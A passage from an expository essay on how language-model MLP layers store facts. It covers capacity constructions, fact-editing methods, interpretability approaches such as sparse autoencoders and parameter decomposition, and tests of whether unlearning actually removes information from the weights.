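The replacement helps because φ makes different keys overlap less. Averaged over the random choice of A and G, φ(k) · φ(k′) equals (k · k′)². Squaring leaves a key's overlap with itself at 1 and shrinks an overlap of 1/32 to about 1/1,000. Using a finite number of neurons, m, adds a random error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which at realistic widths is larger than the squared overlap between different keys. For m = 4,096 the error is 1/64, which is still only half the original overlap of 1/32.

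#### Signal, cross-talk and the margin

As in the linear memory, looking up key i produces a signal and cross-talk. The margin between the right answer and a wrong answer j is

$$\gamma_{ij} = \underbrace{(v_{f(i)} - v_j)\cdot v_{f(i)}\;\|\phi(k_i)\|^2}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_{f(i)} - v_j)\cdot v_{f(t)}\;\,\phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

If the values are random unit vectors, the signal is close to 1. Each cross-talk term is the product of two overlaps, one between values (about $\sqrt{2/d}$ in size) and one between activation vectors (about $1/\sqrt{m}$). The terms have random signs, so F of them add up to about $\sqrt{2F/(md)}$.

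Perfect recall involves about F² comparisons, F facts with up to F wrong answers each. The largest of F² normally distributed numbers lies about $2\sqrt{\log F}$ standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the two gives a worst case of about $\sqrt{8F\log F/(md)}$. The theorem of Garcia and colleagues has the same form, with an unspecified constant C:

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

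The smallest margin stays positive as long as md is larger than C² F log F. The three matrices have 3md parameters, so the parameter count grows in proportion to F log F, as the lower bound requires. In experiments with random keys and values, the smallest margin closely followed the predicted curve.

With d = 1,024, m = 4,096 and 10,000 facts, the cross-talk in a single score is about 100/2,048, or 0.05, compared with 0.1 in the linear memory. If C² is about 8, as the rough argument suggests, this layer holds about 49,000 facts, and one with m = 16,384 holds about 170,000. Adding neurons reduces the noise until m is around d². Beyond that, most of the noise comes from the squared overlaps, which are about 1/d.

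The construction is optimal only in how it scales, though, and its constant factor is poor. The layer with 4,096 neurons holds about as many facts as the best linear memory but has 12 times as many parameters. By the same estimate, the construction stores only 0.06 bits per parameter at any size, compared with about 2 in trained transformers. One reason is that A and G make up two thirds of the parameters but contain no information about the facts. The proof also allows each parameter to use more bits as d grows, so the construction's total size in bits exceeds the lower bound by another logarithmic factor.

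### One fact in this layer

In B, each fact is one rank-one term, $v\,\phi(k)^\top$. The vector φ(k) generally has no zeros, so the fact contributes to every entry of B and uses all m neurons. Subtracting the term deletes the fact. ROME also uses the vector of neuron activations as its key, so a rank-one edit to this layer would act on the same kind of term that stores the fact.

No neuron matters much to any one fact. Among 4,096 neurons, the one with the strongest activation for a given key typically supplies about 1% of the signal, and the average neuron supplies 1/4,096. With 49,000 facts, removing a neuron typically changes the right answer's score about seven times as much through the lost cross-talk as through the lost signal.

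We can't recover the terms from B alone, for the same reasons as in the linear memory.

### Why a barely positive margin isn't enough

So far, the layer has received exactly the key it stores. In a transformer, the input comes through attention, which produces a weighted average of vectors from several positions. When the model looks up the capital of France, the vector reaching the MLP may be mostly "France" with a little of the surrounding words mixed in.

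Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of this with sequences that contain one key among random junk tokens. The model has to output the matching value at the end. They trained a block with attention but no MLP to pick out the key, froze it, and inserted MLPs of various widths, each trained separately on the same 2,048 facts. An MLP stores all the facts once its smallest margin is positive, but the combined model was less accurate than the MLP alone until that margin was clearly above zero. Attention's error grew with the number of junk tokens.

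*MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a summary of the work by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, says the theory requires the distance between the query and the true key to stay below $\sqrt{d/(F \log F)}$, up to a constant. For d = 1,024 and F = 49,000 facts, this is about 4% of the key's length. The tolerance shrinks as the number of facts grows, because a small change in a crowded layer's input can change its output a lot.

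Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off. Transforming the vectors to spread them more evenly let an MLP of a given size store more facts, but a transformer could then retrieve a smaller share of those facts. They could predict this loss well from how steeply the MLP's scores changed with its input.

The training objective also affects how well a transformer can use the facts an MLP stores. In a later experiment by Garcia and colleagues, an MLP trained only to rank the right answer first was perfectly accurate by itself but about 90% accurate inside a transformer. An MLP of the same size trained to reproduce the whole value vector was nearly perfect in both settings. A fact that a transformer can use may therefore take more capacity than one that only meets the storage criterion.

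Measurements of an MLP's capacity can also include facts that attention has memorized. To rule this out, the researchers trained the rest of the transformer around one MLP, then replaced that MLP with another that held different facts, and required the model to give the new answers. When they dropped this requirement and measured only accuracy on the original facts, most of the transformers appeared to store two to eight times as many facts with the same number of MLP parameters, probably because the attention weights were storing some of them.

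### Replacing the whole layer

This replacement test is also an editing method, which Garcia and colleagues call *MLP swapping*. To change some of a model's facts, they train a new MLP on the complete revised list and replace the old one with it, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged.

They tested it on a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books, with each fact worded 16 ways. The score below is the harmonic mean of three accuracies: on edited facts, on rephrased questions about them, and on facts that should stay the same. The editing method AlphaEdit estimates which directions the preserved keys occupy, then removes the part of the edit that would affect those keys.

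| Method | 2% of facts edited | 5% edited | 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

With 10% of the facts edited, ROME installed 83% of the new answers but preserved only 0.1% of the other facts, while MEMIT installed 0.4% and preserved 99.5%. Swapping installed the new answers and preserved the other facts, and it raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on words other than authors' names by only 2%.

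The comparison with ROME favors swapping. Swapping starts from a list of every fact in the layer, and nobody has such a list for a real language model. The researchers also designed the transformer for replaceable MLPs. The fact-storing MLP holds only books and authors, each title and name is a single token, and a small separate component handles the wording of the sentences. ROME ran in a simplified form, without the random preceding text or the penalty term of the original method. The result shows that a layer of facts can be replaceable if the rest of the model is built around it, but it doesn't suggest that anyone could do the same with a layer of Llama.

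The trained MLP in this experiment has 512 neurons for 16,384 facts, or one for every 32, and recalls 99.98% of them correctly by itself. Each fact takes 14 bits because it identifies one of 16,384 authors, so the MLP stores about 0.58 bits per parameter.

### Crowded keys and answers

The bound above assumes random vectors that point evenly in all directions, but vectors in real models cluster. Garcia and colleagues extended the bound to arbitrary keys and values. The number of parameters needed is then proportional to $F \log F \cdot (q_1 q_2 q_3 / s)^2$, where $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are penalties for clustering and $s$ is the strength of the signal.

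The first penalty, $q_1$, measures how much the keys' activation vectors overlap, compared with random ones. When they overlap more, a query activates more unrelated facts. The second, $q_2$, measures the same thing for the answers. The third, $q_3$, is large when the facts a query activates by mistake also have answers that are easily confused with the right one. The number of parameters the construction needs grows with the square of each penalty, so doubling any one of them quadruples that number.

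Answers are most crowded in a relation where many subjects share the same few answers. Such relations also limited the linear memory. With three sports, B affects the scores only through 3m numbers. A and G are random and can't make up for this, so capacity grows only with m, not with md. Training can adjust all three matrices, which is presumably why the small MLPs trained by Nichani and colleagues didn't have this limit.

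Part of the remedy for keys is *whitening*, which multiplies B by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This scales down the directions along which most keys vary and scales up the others. ROME uses the matrix $C^{-1}$ for much the same purpose.

Dugan and colleagues considered the answers alone and measured how well the best possible output could separate each one from the rest. The best output isn't always the answer's own vector. Suppose one answer has the vector (1, 0) and another has (2, 0). If the layer outputs (1, 0), their scores are 1 and 2, so the second answer scores higher. If it outputs (−1, 0), their scores are −1 and −2, so the first scores higher. Dugan and colleagues define *decodability*, ρ, as the worst-case margin of the best outputs, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors. Their construction needs on the order of $F \log V / \rho^2$ parameters.

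In their experiments, ρ predicted the size of MLP needed for a fixed number of facts, with an R² above 0.97 for both constructed and trained MLPs. The largest overlap between any two answers, a more obvious measure, predicted it poorly. Whitening crowded answers made their constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller, but they had produced those answers by stretching evenly spread ones, which is the distortion that whitening reverses.

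Garcia and colleagues also tried vectors from a real model. They recorded 500,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from an MLP layer in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B, and treated samples of up to 16,384 pairs as facts to store. The size of the whitened construction still grew roughly as F log F, so the geometry of real activations doesn't necessarily ruin the scaling. But the pairs came from arbitrary tokens in Wikipedia text, and most of them probably aren't what we would call facts.

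### How far the constructions are from trained layers

The layer with random A and G is the easiest to analyze, but it isn't the most efficient. In the best variant, Garcia and colleagues fit G and then A to the facts by least squares, then compute a whitened B. Each step has a closed-form solution, so they still don't need gradient descent.

The 2025 construction of Dugan and colleagues instead gives each answer a short code, with a length proportional to log V when the answers are well spread. A gated layer maps every key to its answer's code exactly, and a random matrix expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. Producing one number of the code for every key takes about 2F parameters, so the whole code takes on the order of F log V parameters.

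In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain the exact step using keys that have a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A non-linearity that sets negative numbers to zero leaves only neuron i active. That neuron then outputs a weight assigned to the pair (i, j), so a table of d(d − 1) arbitrary numbers fits into a d × d matrix, with one weight per number. For general keys, they choose one matrix at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other.

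Both groups compared their results with the earlier construction of Nichani and colleagues and with MLPs trained by gradient descent. The ratios below are for storing the same number of facts.

| Construction | Compared with Nichani and colleagues' | Compared with a trained MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 construction, by itself | 5–150 times fewer parameters | about 20 times more |
| Best 2026 construction, by itself | 10–104 times fewer | 6–10 times more |
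| Best 2026 construction, in a transformer | 15–63 times fewer | at most 3 times more |

The experiments differ in their details, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The construction of Nichani and colleagues also performs much better than its theoretical guarantee, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\log^{11} V$, or about 40 billion for 10,000 answers. In practice, it trails the newer constructions by a factor of at most about 150, although the gap grows as more facts are stored in a fixed number of dimensions.

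Even the best of these formulas needs several times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. Trained MLPs therefore do something these constructions don't, and nobody has identified what it is. When Dugan and colleagues kept their two-stage design but trained both stages, the gap in parameter count fell from about 20 times to about 4 times.

### A set of neurons for each answer

A public challenge in 2026 posed the same problem for a simpler task. The network reads two tokens and must output one of several labels. The pairs and their labels are random, so the network can only memorize them. Entrants must produce the weights without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimizer.

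The simplest design, one neuron per label, fails for a reason seen earlier with the athletes' names. Suppose Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan should get the label "basketball", and the invented names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan should not. For any neuron, the inputs for the two real names have the same sum as the inputs for the two invented ones. A single neuron therefore can't be active for both real names and silent for both invented ones, or the reverse.

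Two neurons are enough:

| | Michael | Tim | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into neuron 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight into neuron 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Neither neuron activates for the two real names. Michael Duncan activates neuron 1, and Tim Jordan activates neuron 2. If each neuron lowers the score of "basketball" by its activation, the real names score 0 and the invented ones score −1.

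The organizers' solution extends this to all labels. Each label has a set of neurons, and the sets overlap because there are fewer neurons than labels. The input weights keep all of a label's neurons inactive when that label is correct, and activate as many other neurons as possible. The correct label then scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active.

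When the network had to get 90% of the pairs right, trained weights stored about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded ones, though the capacity of the hand-coded weights grew almost as fast with network size. When every pair had to be right, the hand-coded weights fell further behind as the networks grew. Under either requirement, a fully trained network stored about 3.5 times as many facts as a hybrid with hand-coded input weights and trained output weights. Training only the output weights closed much of the gap, so the hand-coded output weights were far from optimal.

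The trained networks didn't look like the hand-coded ones. They seemed to mark a label with active neurons instead of silent ones. Their weights formed three clusters when they held as many facts as the hand-coded networks, but were much more spread out at full capacity.

### Whether trained models use any of these schemes

In the construction of Garcia and colleagues, a fact is one rank-one term in the space of neuron activations, spread over every neuron. The construction's size grows at the same rate as that of trained models, but this doesn't establish that language models store facts the same way, because quite different schemes can also grow at about this rate. In Dugan and colleagues' example with special keys, each number of a fact's code comes from a single active neuron. The challenge's organizers also describe a network with one more neuron than there are input tokens, which can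 memorize every possible pair with only two active neurons per fact. It writes the label's number into the activation of one neuron, while the other supplies a constant. The organizers doubt that training would find this network, but it shows that efficient storage doesn't require spreading each fact over many neurons.

A theorem of Garcia and colleagues seems to offer more direct evidence. It states that an MLP layer *is* a memory of the kind they construct. Take any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_F$ and let $y_i$ be the layer's output for $x_i$. Then, for every input z,

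$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\;\phi(x_i)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\phi(z), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

This rewrites the layer exactly as a sum of rank-one terms, one per example. Because $y_i = B\,\phi(x_i)$, the sum of the terms $y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top$, divided by F, is $B\hat\Sigma$, and the inverse cancels $\hat\Sigma$, leaving $B$.

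The identity requires only that $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse, which takes at least m examples with linearly independent activation vectors. It therefore holds even for an untrained layer with random weights. It also holds for any list of inputs that meets the condition, so the same trained layer can be written as a sum over athletes, capitals or meaningless vectors, depending on the examples chosen. The algebra guarantees this form in advance, as it does in rank-one editing.

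Garcia and colleagues analyze a single layer and don't claim to have found their construction in a trained language model. In July 2026 they listed two questions for future work: how pretrained models store facts, and whether anyone can extract those facts directly from the MLPs.

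## Whether every fact could be located

*Exhaustive localization* means assigning every fact in a model to the specific weights, neurons or directions that store it. Someone who could extract the facts directly from a trained MLP would be close to achieving this. People who say that researchers can or can't locate facts often mean something much weaker.

### What an auditor could do with a location

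Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has memorized a private person's home address. How much it helps to locate facts in the model depends on how precise the locations are and whether the auditor has to specify a fact before locating it.

| What someone can locate | What an auditor could do with it | Does weight sharing rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The layers that matter for a given fact | Choose where to read activations or try an edit | No |
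| A direction or weight change for a given fact, on request | Test whether the model has the fact, and alter it | No |
| Every fact, each with its own part of the weights | Find facts that nobody thought to ask about, and delete chosen ones | Only if the parts must not overlap |

Researchers can already use causal tracing to identify the layers that matter on average, which are the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. But causal tracing hardly helps them choose the best layer to edit for a single fact.

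Locating a fact on request is partly possible. Probes can often read an answer from the subject's activation, and a rank-one edit can change it. But a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location, because the same algebra also works when there is no fact to locate. Kowshik and Feucht note that researchers had earlier used it on image generators to produce pictures of horses wearing hats and trees growing out of church towers.

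Retraining has a similar weakness. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), suggested retraining the lookup layers for athletes with one athlete's sport altered and checking which weights changed. Nanda replied that this can't distinguish an edit to the stored fact from a new fact, added in another layer, that cancels the old one.

Only an exhaustive inventory would reveal facts that the auditor didn't know to look for, such as a secret phrase planted in the training data. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the related goal of reading a network's weights like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. It names superposition as the main obstacle, because each neuron contributes to several features in ways that vary with context.

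When facts share weights, no inventory can assign each fact weights of its own. The model with 122 invented people for every neuron, for example, had too few neurons to give each person one. An inventory could still list overlapping parts. Someone who builds a layer by formula has such an inventory, with one rank-one term per fact. But infinitely many lists of terms add up to the same weights, so the finished weights alone aren't enough to work out which list was used.

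### The argument from memorization

The argument against being able to locate every fact starts from the claim that arbitrary facts have no common structure for a network to exploit. If so, a table of these facts has no short description, and a network that stores it efficiently has to use the same weights for different facts. Any account of how the network stores the table would then have to be long, and it could not assign each fact its own weights.

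The claim about structure comes from the fourth post in the *Fact Finding* series, in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team discusses memorization. In the post, a task is *pure memorization* if earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

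The team distinguishes *macrofeatures*, which many inputs share, from *microfeatures*, which belong to one input or a few closely related ones. Among athletes, "the first name is George" is a macrofeature and "this is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. In pure memorization, no macrofeature of the input predicts the answer, so the intermediate steps of the lookup can only be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. For example, a neuron might activate at 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and other values for everyone else.

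Each neuron is then a lookup table, and the layer adds the tables together. This description is exact, but it applies to any network on any finite set of inputs. A neuron in an image classifier may also have a more useful description, such as "detects a vertical edge on the left". The team argues that pure memorization has no such description.

Some experimental evidence supports this. The team trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels and found neither sparse activity nor meaningful intermediate states. They left the experiments out of the series because the results were all negative.

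Real facts are often less arbitrary than these labels. The team calls the mixed case "memorization with rules of thumb". In English plurals, for example, adding "s" usually works, but "children" has to be memorized. Even their athlete facts partly fit this description, because the last token of a name predicts the sport better than chance. Facts can also predict each other, which lets a network store them together in less capacity than it would need to store them separately. In these cases, the network could have interpretable intermediate states for the regular part, but not for the exceptions.

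The toy networks of Ravfogel and colleagues memorized random facts and had interpretable subject vectors, but those vectors already contained the answers. The essay excludes features of this kind, such as "plays basketball", because they become available only after the lookup, so the networks are not a counterexample.

The second step, which infers a long description from a lack of structure, is sound, because arbitrary facts require a minimum number of bits however the model is decomposed. If a model of GPT-3's size stored 2 bits per parameter and held only random biographies, a complete list of them would take up about 44 gigabytes, and reading it at one biography per second would take more than 230 years.

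A long inventory could still be usable. A telephone directory has no short description either, but people can use it because they can search it, and a computer could easily search 44 gigabytes. The argument therefore rules out a short inventory of arbitrary facts and one in which facts share no weights, but it leaves open a long inventory whose parts overlap.

The essay allows for this too, since it makes an exception for writing out the whole lookup table. But such a table adds little to what the auditor could learn by asking the model. To fill in the table for one neuron, a researcher has to run the model on every name and record the activation. The table covers only the names the researcher supplied, so it can't reveal facts about anyone else.

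### Studying what the lookup produces

Having failed to reverse-engineer how the model looks up athletes' sports, Nanda and colleagues advise treating the early MLP layers much like the table of token vectors. That table contains one vector per token, so nobody expects an explanation of how it turns a token into its vector, but the vectors may have structure worth studying. Researchers could likewise leave the early layers unexplained and study the vector that comes out for "Michael Jordan".

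An auditor who gives up on locating every fact can still investigate individual facts. The auditor can give the model a name and use probes to read the person's attributes without knowing which neurons supplied them. The auditor still has to choose which name and attribute to check.

Lawrence Chan, commenting on the series, similarly wrote that in the worst case, a model that hashes its inputs and looks up the result has no non-trivial interpretable features to recover. His example of pure memorization was the *canary string*, a random sequence that developers put in documents to detect later whether a model trained on them. Language models can often recite such strings, even though nothing about the first half of one predicts the second.

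Chan hoped that this would matter less for understanding dangerous capabilities, because researchers might still recognize the circuits that use a model's facts even if nobody can explain how the model looks them up. This depends on the interesting reasoning happening outside the memorized part, which he hoped was true but did not claim to have shown.

In a later review of the project, Nanda called its results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches, including the *transcoder*, a simpler network that imitates an MLP layer using sparse features. He also acknowledged that few researchers had built on the work.

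### One feature for every name

The features a sparse autoencoder learns might provide an inventory of stored facts without anyone having to explain how the model looks them up. Chan thought a wide enough autoencoder would probably find a feature for Michael Jordan. He was less sure what it could do with a canary string, which has no internal structure.

An autoencoder might need an enormous number of features to locate every fact. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When the autoencoder's output replaced that layer's activations, the model predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training compute. A model of GPT-3's shape has room for up to 7.4 billion random biographies. Even 1% of that would be 74 million biographies, more than four times the number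 of features, and the autoencoder also needs features for grammar, topics and everything else in the text.

A wider autoencoder has more features but doesn't necessarily reveal more of the model, because one broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey point out that, in the extreme, a transcoder could give every training example its own feature, memorizing its training data without uncovering any general pattern in the model.

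A feature for a person would also identify a subject rather than a fact. It could show that the model distinguishes Michael Jordan from other people, but not what the model knows about him. Even an invented name could have a distinctive vector if the early layers partly scramble names. The features would be most useful as a list of subjects to probe, provided each subject appeared in the autoencoder's training text.

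### Splitting the weights into simple parts

*Parameter decomposition* tries to divide up the weights themselves, which is harder. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the sky is blue as an example. The mechanism that stores this fact may use neurons scattered over several layers. But if we write all of the model's weights as one long vector, the mechanism could still be one of several vectors that add up to it. Changing the weights along the mechanism's vector changes the output when the model uses the fact, but we should be able to subtract the whole vector without any effect when the model doesn't use it.

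The method splits the model's weights into a sum of vectors, with as few as possible needed for any one input. It also favors vectors that have low rank and involve few layers.

These requirements can help to choose among the many ways of splitting a matrix because they take into account its inputs, which provide information the matrix doesn't contain. For example, we can split the two-by-two identity matrix along the coordinate axes or along rotated ones. If every input lies along one of the coordinate axes, the unrotated split needs only one term per input, while the rotated split needs both terms for every input.

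In the toy model that represents five features in two dimensions, the method recovered all five weight vectors, whereas a singular value decomposition could have found at most two. The recovered vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones but were about 10% too short. In another network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, although some components also partly represented a second function.

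This first method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced the computation by splitting each matrix into rank-one parts. There can be more of these parts than the rank of the matrix. A small network predicts which parts matter for an input, and training then turns the others down by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. The experiments still used toy models.

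Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey extended the approach to a language model. Their version also searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts that does the most damage when switched off. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they decomposed the 28 million outside the token tables. They found about 10,000 rank-one parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

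The number of parts hardly changed when the researchers halved the maximum allowed or raised it up to fourfold, so the method doesn't seem to split features merely because it has room. But 10,000 parts is a small number if each fact needs its own. At 2 bits per parameter, 28 million parameters could hold about 1.2 million random biographies, or 120 for each part. A model this small may store far fewer facts, and nobody has counted them. The parts the researchers describe mostly respond to things like opening brackets, forms of "to be" and the first character of an emoticon.

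The method could also miss rare facts. The rank-one parts don't add up exactly to the original weights, so a leftover matrix makes up the difference. Removing this matrix raises the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but that is the loss the original model had after 82% of its training compute. A fact that matters once in ten million tokens has almost no effect on average loss, so the leftover matrix could contain many such facts. The count that stayed constant also left out parts active less than once per million tokens.

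#### Parts that suffice and parts that matter

One of their examples shows that a small set of parts can misleadingly appear to contain an association, in this case between "princess" and "her". After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six rank-one parts switched on, the probability rose to 0.895. But when the researchers switched the most damaging combination of the other parts back on, it fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts held up much better under the same kind of test, with a probability of 0.443.

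The six parts were enough to produce the answer, but they did little to suppress parts of the model that favor other words. Finding the smallest set of weights that reproduces a fact could likewise miss the weights that suppress other words. The whole decomposition isn't fully robust either. After a longer search for damaging combinations, its predictions no longer resembled the model's, although the researchers doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

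Facts packed close to capacity may be especially hard to separate in this way. In a linear memory with 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 facts, keeping only one fact's term preserves its answer but removes cross-talk of about 0.1 from every other answer's score. A method that tries to reproduce all the model's probabilities might treat unrelated facts as necessary because their cross-talk affects those probabilities.

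It is also unclear whether the approach scales. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers wrote that it was "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A reader doubted that it would work for circuits that a model uses on most tokens. This should be less of a problem for facts, since a model uses any given fact only occasionally.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious, calling the full decomposition of large models a "costly and risky endeavor". They propose decomposing only the weights that process chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large catch-all component. They tested this on toy models and small language models. The method could make locating facts on request more rigorous, but the auditor would still have to choose what to look for.

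### Separating memorized weights in bulk

Some researchers have instead tried to separate memorized material from general abilities without identifying individual items. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, do this by estimating *curvature*, or how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in different directions.

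For each weight matrix, they collect the activations that enter it and the gradients of the loss at its output. They find the principal directions $v_j$ of the activations and $u_i$ of the gradients, then write the matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The curvature along each rank-one part $u_i v_j^\top$ is roughly the product of how strongly the activations vary along $v_j$ and how strongly the gradients vary along $u_i$.

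The loss on a single memorized passage is very sensitive to changes in the weights along certain directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the loss looks nearly flat along them when the researchers average over many texts. Directions that affect the loss on many texts keep a high average curvature. Removing the flattest directions from the weights should therefore affect memorized passages more than general abilities.

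The researchers tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. In three of its later layers, they kept the parts with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual MLP weights to remove.

| | Unedited model | Flattest parts removed | BalancedSubnet |
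|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages still recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Memorized historical quotations still recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those it had trained on, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. So the weights it selected were not a general store of memorized text. The curvature method generalized better, and it needed examples of memorized text only to choose which layers to edit.

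The edit harmed factual recall less than recitation but more than logical reasoning. The edited model kept 74–86% of its original accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory, and 93–99% when the prompt included a source. It kept 95–106% on logical reasoning, but 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

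Accuracy on company CEOs fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. The researchers attribute the difference to how often each kind of fact appears in training text, although they had to use a different model to estimate which kinds appear more often. Company CEOs were also the relation that no linear map could read from GPT-J's activations, so models may store these facts in an unusually irregular way.

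These results don't identify a location specific to facts. Most remembered facts survived the removal, and arithmetic declined more than factual recall. The individual rank-one parts can't correspond to individual facts, because the method, like a singular value decomposition, uses perpendicular directions. Merullo and colleagues conclude that memorization is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

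### Removing a fact or hiding it

One practical way to test a fact's supposed location is to delete what is there and check whether the fact is gone. Developers already try to make models *unlearn* private or dangerous information. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, notes that methods that change a model's weights generally rely on the model's answers to test questions as evidence of what information remains. A model could fail those questions because the fact is gone or because something now blocks the answer.

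Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Suppose a developer tries to remove a thousand people's birth years from a model. An attacker then trains the model on 800 of them and asks about the other 200. One person's birth year doesn't reveal another's, so this training can't bring back the 200 if the weights no longer contain them. The test relies on the same lack of common structure that makes memorized facts hard to interpret.

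With unlearning methods of the time, this kind of retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the information had stayed in the weights. One plausible explanation is that the methods had disrupted something all the facts depend on, such as a step that reads them out, and retraining on some facts repaired it for the rest.

The result applies to unlearning in general and doesn't show how well a method would work if it first located each fact precisely. BalancedSubnet selects particular weights, but Merullo and colleagues tested it and their own method by checking what the models recited, including from shifted starting points. These checks can't show whether the information would return after retraining.

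Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the facts were added in separate fine-tuning than when the model learned them in its original training. Edited facts can stand out in a weight matrix in a way that ordinary facts don't. A convincing test of whether a fact can be located therefore has to use facts from the original training.

In a linear memory, subtracting a fact's own rank-one term would remove the fact. No amount of training on unrelated facts could restore it, and the other facts would lose only a little cross-talk. Doing the same in a language model, without damaging its other knowledge, would be much better evidence that the fact had been located than a successful edit, which can leave the old fact in place.
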